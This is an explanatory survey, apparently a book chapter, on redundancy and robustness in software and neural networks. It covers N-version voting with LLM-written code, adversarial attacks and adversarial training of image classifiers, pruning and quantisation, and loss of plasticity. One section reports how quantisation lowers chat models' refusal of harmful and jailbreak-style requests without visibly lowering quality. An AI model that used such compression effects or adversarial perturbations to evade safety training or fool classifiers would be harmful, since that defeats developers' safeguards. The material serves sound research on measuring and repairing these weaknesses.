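Measuring how common such shared mistakes are takes more than one task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed any of three basic tests, they measured reliability as the share of programs, or of voting groups, that passed every remaining test for a problem. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of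 three and 0.91 for groups of five.

If the failures had been independent, the gain would have been more than twice as large. The next table shows what share of the possible gain groups of three achieved, depending on what their members had in common.

| What varied | Share of the gain if it was the same for all three | Share of the gain if it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
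| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and the best pairing achieved 59% of the possible gain. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that possible gain as if every test for a problem were equally hard, so part of the shortfall reflects differences in difficulty between tests. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect.

Even so, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.98 alone, and the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Adding diversity may mean using versions that are less reliable than the best one. The study did not include the largest models, so the figures may differ for stronger systems.

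Programs that fail on different inputs may still share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, which asked whether matching values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns. Most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. A designer who counts failure patterns would overestimate how diverse such a group is.

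### When extra versions are worth their cost

Three versions once cost about three times as much to write as one. Coding agents greatly reduce that cost, but the system still has to run every version on every input, and someone has to maintain them all. In the 2026 experiment, voting among three versions required two million extra runs for a million inputs and prevented about 256 failures on average, or one for every 7,800 extra runs. At that rate, ignoring writing and maintenance costs, using three versions is worthwhile if a failure costs more than 7,800 runs. A short calculation in a missile-warning system easily meets that condition, but a program that is expensive to run and whose errors do little harm is much less likely to.

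Testing may be a cheaper way to get much of the same benefit. The version with 10,469 failures had about a 12% chance of passing its 200 acceptance tests, and another 500 tests would almost certainly have exposed it. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 tests but only a 1% chance of passing 11,000. These tests need a trusted source of correct answers. Without one, developers can run several versions against each other and investigate every disagreement, which reveals a shared fault if at least one version doesn't have it. The extra versions then need to run only during development. Knight and Leveson complained that hardly any experiment had compared N-version programming with other uses of the same money, such as better testing or formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification).

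Two versions can be enough if the system has a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. If each version fails independently on 1% of inputs, both fail on only 0.01%, while a majority vote of three would fail on 0.03%. But the trains stop on about 2% of inputs, so the railway gives up some service to gain safety and avoid needing a third program. A shared mistake is as harmful here as in a vote, because two programs that make the same error agree.

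Extra versions are hardest to justify where safety requirements are strictest. US aviation rules allow critical aircraft systems about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates. A million tests without a failure show only that a program probably fails less than about three times in a million. A designer who claims much greater reliability for a group of versions must assume that they fail independently, and experiments on students and coding agents contradict that assumption.

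## What image classifiers lose in accuracy when trained to resist attack

Random tests estimate how often a program fails in normal use, but they poorly predict what happens when someone searches for inputs that make it fail. Image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "truck", are very vulnerable to such a search. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the network give a wrong answer.

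Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured how attacks affect accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 95.09% of unaltered test images correctly. Colour values in these images range from 0 to 255. When an attack could change each value by 1, accuracy fell to 57.86%. It fell to 8.94% with changes of up to 2, and to zero with changes of up to 8, about 3% of the range.

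### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to minimise the expected loss:

average of L(x, y; θ)

Here x is an image, y is its correct class, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Adversarial training minimises the expected worst-case loss instead:

average of [the largest L(x + δ, y; θ) for any change δ within the limit ε]

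Usually the limit means that no colour value may change by more than ε.

Finding the exact worst change is too hard for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with a method called projected gradient descent. The method calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, then moves each value a small step in that direction. It repeats this several times and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Developers then update the network to reduce its loss on the altered image. With ten attack steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

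Training a classifier to resist attack has drawbacks besides the extra computation. Hou and Liu trained the same network design against attacks of different strengths and tested each version with a 20-step attack.

| Largest change in training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, changes up to 4 | Accuracy, changes up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
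| 1 | 93.09% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2 | 91.11% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4 | 88.51% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8 | 84.07% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

The first two points of lost accuracy bring the largest gain in robustness. Going from the fourth row to the fifth lowers accuracy by another 4.4 points and raises robustness by 6.5 points against the strongest attack, but by almost nothing against the weaker one.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If all errors do equal harm and attackers always use changes of up to 8, the network in the last row does less harm than the ordinary one only when more than about 20% of its images come from attackers. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as any other error, the threshold falls to about 0.25%.

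### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explained the loss with a simple mathematical model in which a classifier predicts a label of either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred a tiny distance η from zero on the label's side.

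Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 largely cancels the random variation, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature adds very little to this, because a classifier that minimizes errors follows it only when the average of the weak ones is within about 0.005 of zero, which happens in about 0.6% of cases.

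If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η, the strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst and keeps its sign. The weak features' centre moves from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, so their average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. Averaging works much like a majority vote among redundant programs, and both can fail when errors are not independent. The weak features' errors are independent in normal use, but the attacker pushes them all the same way.

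A classifier can't avoid the problem by combining the strong and weak features more cleverly. In five of every 100 unaltered cases, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones nearly always point to the correct label. If an attacker alters all 100, the strong feature is right in 95 and the weak ones point the wrong way. The classifier can't tell these two kinds of conflict apart. If it has 99% accuracy, it can make only one error in the 100 unaltered cases, so it can follow the strong feature in at most one of the five conflicts. It therefore follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of the 95 attacked cases, and gets at most 19 right.

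The general theorem covers any classifier and any attack of strength 2η or more. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is at most e, then

robust accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19 times e. A classifier with at least 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with at least 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures. Between 95% and 99% standard accuracy, each extra percentage point lowers the limit by 19 points. Like the optimal controller that had almost no stability margin, the classifier that does best under expected conditions depends on small quantities that are easy to disturb.

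More training data would not help here, because the conflict is in the data distribution itself. But the result depends on the attack being strong enough to reverse the weak features. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still be right about 98% of the time, and a classifier could use them safely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the tradeoff as holding for some distributions.

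Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Simple classifiers trained only on features that correlated fairly well with the label were robust without adversarial training. Adding features with weaker correlations raised accuracy but lowered robustness. They also found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when there are few training images, most clearly on MNIST. With more images, networks trained without it were more accurate.

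### Whether real images force the tradeoff

In the model, the two labels overlap because any set of weak-feature values can occur with either one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that real image classes don't overlap like this. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack moves an image by at most 0.031. They also found gaps of more than twice the attack's size in three other collections, after removing a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from two of them.

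Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust when classes are this far apart. It assigns an image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. Suppose every picture of a cat is at least 0.2 from every picture of a dog, and an attacker moves a cat picture by 0.03. The altered picture is within 0.03 of a cat picture and at least 0.17 from any dog picture, so the classifier still returns "cat".

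This classifier requires every possible image of a cat or a dog, whereas a real one has only its training set. Large distances between classes also show only that confusion between them is avoidable, and do not help a learner much in finding the right boundary. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and two different photographs will usually differ a lot in at least one of them, even if both show cats.

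Yang and colleagues blamed current training methods for the loss of accuracy. Robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones, which suggests that they had failed to generalise. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the three robust methods and improved their accuracy on both unaltered and attacked test images.

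Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that learning an accurate and robust classifier can take an impractical amount of data, even if one exists. In their example, each input has several strong features that are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. Another feature also gives the label, but its value is so small that an attacker can erase it. A learner that uses this small feature is always right on unaltered inputs, but a robust learner has to learn the arbitrary rule. Because that rule has no pattern, the robust learner can only memorise the combinations in its training data.

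For a training set of 1,000 examples, their proof uses 16 strong features. Each feature doubles the number of possible combinations, giving 65,536. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these, and the learner has to guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%. The two classes are still far apart in Yang and colleagues' sense, because inputs with different labels always differ in at least one strong feature.

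Real images do have patterns, so this is a worst case. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of research on data and robustness, describes the opposite case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a learner can find a robust linear classifier for well-separated data without a large training set. Experiments are needed to show where photographs fall between these extremes. Prach and Lampert found that larger training sets reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Networks designed for robustness could also fit their training images robustly, so lack of capacity was not the main obstacle.

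Prach and Lampert also found features similar to the weak ones in the 2018 model. Some components of the images vary so little that a small attack can overwrite them, yet networks using only those components still classified unaltered images well. This supports Tsipras and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary networks are fragile. It doesn't show that a robust network must be less accurate, because the components that vary more might contain the same information in a form that is harder to learn.

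The findings about data are compatible because more images can improve robust networks while improving ordinary ones faster, since ordinary networks can use every feature. The 2018 theorem proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but the evidence on real images suggests that the loss comes more from the difficulty of learning than from a fixed limit. In either case, a developer with a limited training set loses accuracy by training for robustness.

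### How large the loss is in published models

Papers on robust classifiers usually don't report how accurate an ordinary model would be on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary models with 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table gives averages, with gaps in percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than the CIFAR sets.

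| Images and limit on the attack | Models | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the combined change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, each value by 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, each value by 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

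Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model exaggerates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary model often has a better architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections). The last column includes only the 90 robust models for which Bunzel found the published accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. It leaves out another 94, for which he had to use a similar architecture. Even the exact matches are imperfect, because different researchers trained the robust and ordinary versions with different methods and sometimes different data.

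The most robust model on the main CIFAR-10 test has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% on images attacked with AutoAttack. On unaltered images, the best ordinary model has 99.5% accuracy, so the robust model is 5.9 points lower and makes about 13 times as many errors. The 75.28% figure is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might find changes that AutoAttack misses.

On ImageNet, robust models' average accuracy was 25 points below the best ordinary model's in 2019 but only about 14 points below in 2024. These figures don't cover later methods, because the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024. They also don't show whether robust training has to reduce accuracy on real images. Yang and colleagues agree that existing training methods reduce it, but dispute that the loss is unavoidable.

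### Methods that reduce the loss

One approach is to use weaker attacks on some of the training images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this on images that a network normally classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack a tenth of the usual strength. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected the network's robustness and, at an appropriate strength, improved its ordinary accuracy. Weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

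Wang and colleagues' method weakens the attack on borderline images and adds a penalty that makes the network's outputs change more smoothly between altered versions of an image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.92% with standard adversarial training to 83.69%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 47.94%. Both improved, so standard adversarial training had not reached the limit where gaining one means losing some of the other. The gains are small, though, and they shrink to about a quarter of a percentage point each against the best of the four methods they reproduced for comparison.

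Developers can also decide in advance how much accuracy they are willing to lose. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) set a limit of five points for networks that identify where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar image in a database. Standard adversarial training produced no usable version within that limit. Their method also penalises the network if its description of an attacked image moves away from the original network's description of the unaltered one. Within the limit, the method raised one model's success rate under attack from zero to 47.3%. Standard adversarial training exceeded that only by giving up about three times as much accuracy.

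The limit applied to the images used to choose the final version. On two test collections with very different conditions, the new method lowered accuracy by up to 24 points. Protecting a network against small malicious changes may therefore make it worse at coping with large natural ones.

Hybrids instead combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. A simple hybrid could average the probabilities the two assign to each class, weighting the robust classifier 60% and the ordinary one 40%. If the robust classifier gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, its weighted lead for "cat" is 51 points. The ordinary classifier can contribute at most 40 points to "dog", so an attacker who controls it completely still can't change the answer. If the robust classifier gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 40%, its weighted lead is only 3 points, and the ordinary classifier effectively decides.

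Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one works well if the robust classifier is confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. The ordinary classifier then corrects many of its errors on unaltered images and rarely overrules its correct answers. But an attacker can succeed without making the robust classifier wrong, by making it unsure enough for the ordinary one to decide the answer. Bunzel reports that a hybrid called MixedNUTS has the smallest accuracy gap of the 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 test, 4.27 points below the best ordinary model.

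Combining classifiers works much less well when the method ignores which of them an attacker can control. Hou and Liu tested an ensemble of five networks, each trained against a different strength of attack. Its accuracy was 94.46% on unaltered images but only 20.13% under changes of up to 8, less than half that of its most robust member under attack. The ensemble also needed five times as many parameters as a single network.

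The paper's own method trains a single network that takes the expected strength of attack as an extra input and uses it to adjust its internal signals. This adds 4.6% to the number of parameters. With the correct setting for each test, the network reaches 93.85% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.16% under changes of up to 8. In practice, an operator has to choose the setting without knowing which images an attacker has altered. Always using the setting for strong attacks gives 87.44% accuracy on unaltered images, which is still 3.4 points better than standard adversarial training. Using the setting for no attack gives 11.68% accuracy under changes of up to 8. If errors on altered and unaltered images are equally harmful, the setting for strong attacks is the better choice once about 16% of images come from attackers who make changes of up to 8.

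## What compressed neural networks lose

Protecting a network against attack takes extra computation, but most developers who put one on a phone or a rented server want it to be smaller and need less computation. They have two main ways to compress it. Pruning sets some of the network's weights, the parameters that multiply its internal signals, to zero. Quantisation stores every weight with fewer bits, and so less precisely. Both exploit the redundancy in trained networks, which varies a lot between parts of a network.

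### Rounding error and memory

Developers usually prune the weights closest to zero, because these affect the signals least. The simplest form of quantisation takes a group of weights and rounds each one to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the gap between neighbouring values is

step = (highest weight − lowest weight) / 15

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.15 to 0.15 and each is stored in 4 bits. The 16 available values are 0.02 apart, so a weight of 0.093 becomes 0.09, and no weight changes by more than 0.01. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the largest error is about 0.0006.

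If one more weight in the group is 1.35, the 4-bit step grows to 0.1, the weight of 0.093 becomes 0.05, and all the weights from −0.15 to 0.15 are rounded to just four values. Developers limit the damage from such outliers by using small groups, but they then have to store a step and a lowest value for each group. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested formats with groups of 64, in which this adds half a bit per weight. A model with 8 billion weights then takes up 16 GB at 16 bits, 8.5 GB at 8 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 saves 7.5 GB, while going from 8 to 4 saves only 4 GB.

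### Image classifiers with nearly the same average

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for losses that average accuracy doesn't show. They trained 30 networks for each level of pruning on each of three image datasets, to separate the effects of pruning from random differences between training runs. They also quantised networks after training. The table gives their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

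| Compression | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images whose usual answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit quantisation | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit quantisation (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

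Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the effect was uneven across classes. In 170 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall figure, and the classes that got worse lost far more on average than the others gained.

The smallest counts in the table mean little. Each class had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about 50 of the 1,000 would be flagged even if compression affected all classes equally. The 16-bit networks were almost as accurate as the originals, yet the usual answer still changed for about 2,000 images, probably because the networks were nearly tied between answers on them. The counts at 70% and 90% pruning are much too large to explain this way.

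The images whose classification changed after compression were already hard for uncompressed networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 images and found that 44% of those whose classification changed required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and a different answer to a mislabelled image is not necessarily worse.

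Other results are clearer evidence of harm. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the photographs whose classifications changed after compression disproportionately showed uncommon attributes. On ImageNet, pruning 90% of the weights reduced accuracy by about 5% of its original value on ordinary photographs, but by 40% on photographs with one kind of added noise. Many of the weights that seemed unnecessary on clean images had made the network more robust to noisy ones.

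### Layers that compensate for each other

In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score for every possible next word. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used this to measure how much each layer directly contributes to the score of the model's preferred word. The researchers tested a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the same layer's output for other prompts.

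When researchers disabled an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier in the text, a later attention layer often contributed more to the score of the model's preferred word. Other late layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less once the disabled layer no longer raised it. In the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score, so disabling a layer that contributes 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

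Nobody designed this redundancy. It appeared in McGrath and colleagues' model even though they trained it without dropout, which was an earlier explanation because it trains a network to work with missing parts. The compensation has limits. Disabling early layers did a lot of harm, and *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) found that developers who remove whole layers must always keep the last one, which has no later layer to compensate for it. Compensation can also mislead a developer who tests layers one at a time, because if either of two layers can do a job, each looks unnecessary, even though removing both could do serious damage.

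### A single weight that the model cannot lose

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a single weight in Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, whose loss the other weights could not compensate for. Setting it to zero cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%, about what guessing would achieve. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead cut accuracy only to 69.2%.

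The critical weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large signal and produces an enormous value in the running total. Later layers add to the total without replacing it, so this value stays the same size through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt. One effect is to keep the scores of very common words low. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous value without the weight recovered only about 43% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also have other effects.

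McGrath and colleagues would probably have missed such a weight, because they replaced a layer's output with its output for other prompts, which contains the same enormous value.

Protecting these weights takes little extra storage once a developer has located them. Yu and colleagues searched with a single prompt and found at most six in each model they examined. They stored these weights exactly and reduced the other outliers to a set limit, which let simple rounding work with much larger groups of weights. In the earlier example, storing the weight of 1.35 separately would bring the step for the rest of its group back to 0.02.

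A network can also learn to do without a critical weight. The blog post *Superweight Surgery* describes removing one from OLMo-1B, a smaller language model, and then training a small patch that recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch spread the weight's function over a different set of connections instead of recreating the weight. The model had depended on that weight because of how its training turned out, not because the task required it.

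### Long inputs, rare subjects and other languages

Eight-bit quantisation does little harm to language models on most tests. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with their quantised versions on 9,700 examples, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Two 8-bit methods lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Three 4-bit methods lowered it by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points.

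The 4-bit losses were much larger when a model had to find a fact in a long text, and they grew with the length of the text. The worst method, BNB-nf4, is the default 4-bit option in two popular software libraries. Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points with this method on a retrieval test in 26 languages, while Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size, gained 0.6. Even at 8 bits, one version of Llama-3.1 70B lost 11.1 points on a test of reasoning about whole books.

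When the models wrote biographies, 4-bit quantisation reduced factual accuracy by up to 3.7 points for the most famous people and by less for obscure ones. Hooker and colleagues' results might suggest that obscure people would see the larger drop, but the original models already did badly on them and had less accuracy to lose.

Results are also mixed on whether quantization harms some languages more than others. In Mekala and colleagues' retrieval test, the 4-bit methods lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English, by up to 14 in other widely used languages and by up to 8.4 in languages with little text online. In translation, *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found the steepest losses in languages the models already handled worst, such as Zulu, and sharp losses in every language pair at 2 bits. But *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not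 Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no extra loss outside English when it applied a different method to Llama 3.3 70B.

The measured loss also depends on the choice of test questions. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), a small Qwen model lost 1.00% after quantisation on questions originally written in Swahili but 11.65% on questions translated into Swahili. A developer who tested only on the original Swahili questions would conclude that quantisation had done almost no harm.

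Many quantisation methods use sample texts to decide how to round, so choosing better samples might reduce the loss. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) got its best result with samples in several languages, but the improvement was modest. *RSQ* (2025) found that longer samples did not clearly improve performance on long inputs.

Another repair is to add a small correction for each language. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, tried this on two small models quantised to 3 bits. Quantisation had worsened their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Each correction added 0.12% to the number of parameters and took less than 20 minutes to train. For languages with non-Latin scripts, the corrections reversed 70–83% of the increase in perplexity but recovered only 17–28% of the accuracy lost on a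 multilingual exam, so perplexity alone greatly overstates the repair.

### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and quantisation can change how often the models refuse. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate a Llama model's answers to 1,067 difficult questions. The share of unsafe answers was 7.4% at 16 bits, 7.8% at 4 bits and 13.5% at 2 bits. At 2 bits, gibberish and repetition also rose from 0.7% to 6.3% of answers. QUIK, the 4-bit method that worked well on the Llama model, was the least safe of three methods on a Mistral model.

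A developer who sees gibberish knows that something is wrong, but a drop in refusals is harder to notice when the model still writes well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for such drops in 51 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, the quality score stayed within two points of the original model's or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The next table counts these hidden failures by format. Its last column uses an AI judge's labels, which gave smaller maximum changes than the study's direct measure of refusal.

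| Format | Versions tested | Hidden failures | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The first five formats belong to one family, in which the damage begins at about 3 bits. But AWQ and GPTQ did far more harm at 4 bits than Q2_K did at 2, so the number of bits is a poor guide to safety when comparing different methods.

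Kaya found that 4-bit quantisation can also make a model refuse more. On prompts designed to get around refusals, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time in its original form and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests phrased in a similar way, so it was no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In a separate test, harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kadadekar had found that refusals fell by more than 20 points in two 4-bit versions of the same Llama model. The two studies used different requests and different quantised versions, and either difference could explain the conflict.

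To test whether any change of the same size would have these effects, Kaya randomly altered both models' weights by as much as rounding does. The average effect across six random alterations was close to zero, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. Applying half of the real rounding error to the Llama model still lowered compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, so a developer who checked only general quality would probably miss such a shift.

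There is little evidence that developers can repair this damage. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety behaviour during quantisation. It reduced harmful answers more than the best alternative, but the damage it repaired came from further training on harmful examples, not from compression. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and testing every 4-bit version against its original, since no 8-bit version shifted significantly.

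A developer with 5 GB of memory can't follow the first recommendation for a model with 8 billion weights. The realistic options are its 4-bit version, at 4.5 GB, and an 8-bit version of a model with half as many weights, at 4.25 GB. Comparing the 4-bit version with its original shows what compression damaged, but the developer also needs to test the smaller model to choose between the two options.

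## Training that reduces a network's ability to learn and to vary its answers

Ordinary training can use up capacity that a network will need later, even though it doesn't damage the network by removing or rounding weights, as compression does. A network trained on one task after another can gradually lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A language model trained intensively to give correct or popular answers can lose much of the variety in its outputs.

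### Two thousand tasks of equal difficulty

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) made a long series of tasks from ImageNet by taking its 1,000 classes two at a time. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next, stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new ones. They reset the weights that feed its two outputs before each task but kept all the others.

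The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder on average than early ones. Each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting old pairs could not lower the score. A fall in accuracy therefore meant that the network had become worse at learning.

On early tasks, networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a fall from 89% to 77%, so the error rate roughly doubled. Accuracy declined in many network designs and at every step size (how far each update moves the weights). Networks trained with the step size that worked best on the first two tasks ended up less accurate than the linear network.

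The problem may not appear until a network has learned many tasks. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time, training on all the available images at each stage. They compared it with new networks trained from scratch on the same classes. Up to 40 classes, the network that kept training did better because its earlier learning helped. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a new network.

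The ability to learn declined most in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard method that developers also use on language models. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot did worse after each change. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every trial. Researchers usually stop such experiments at 3 million steps, before the collapse. A default setting that allowed very large updates caused part of the damage, but correcting it only slowed the decline.

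### What the network loses

A network starts its first task with small random weights. After many tasks, it starts the next with weights that suit the previous one, but is otherwise unchanged. Dohare and colleagues tested what the random weights had provided by training networks on 800 versions of the MNIST digits, each with its pixels rearranged differently.

Some units, the elements that make up each layer, stopped working. In the most common design, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the total is negative for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights don't affect the network's answer, so training never changes those weights. After 800 tasks, up to 25% of the units were inactive in this way, or about 60% when the network was trained with Adam, a widely used method for setting the size of weight updates.

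The weights also grew. Large weights often make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, so training steps small enough for the steep directions make slow progress in the others.

Finally, the units' outputs became more alike. The researchers measured this with effective rank, roughly the number of different features that a layer provides. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the layer's total signal strength, then

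effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A layer with four equally strong features has an effective rank of 4. If one feature has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the layer's effective rank is about 1.2. That layer may be good enough for the current task, but it gives the network little to use in learning the next one.

These changes do not explain every case. Dropout worsened the loss of plasticity but left all three measures about the same. Yang and colleagues had found that dropout improved some robust image classifiers, so a technique that helps a network trained once can harm one that has to keep learning.

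### Resetting the least-used units

Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates how a change in each weight would affect the loss, and each update then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Dohare and colleagues' version, continual backpropagation, adds four operations to each update:

1. Score every hidden unit by its contribution to the next layer. The contribution is the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. The new score is 99% of the old score plus 1% of the current contribution.
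2. Count the units in each layer that are old enough to replace, meaning that they have gone through a set number of updates since their last reset.
3. Multiply that count by a very small replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
4. When the total passes 1, reset the lowest-scoring unit that is old enough, and subtract 1 from the total. The unit gets new random incoming weights, while its outgoing weights, score and age all go to zero.

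A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's answers. The zero weights also give it the lowest possible score, so the age rule protects it until training has had time to make it useful.

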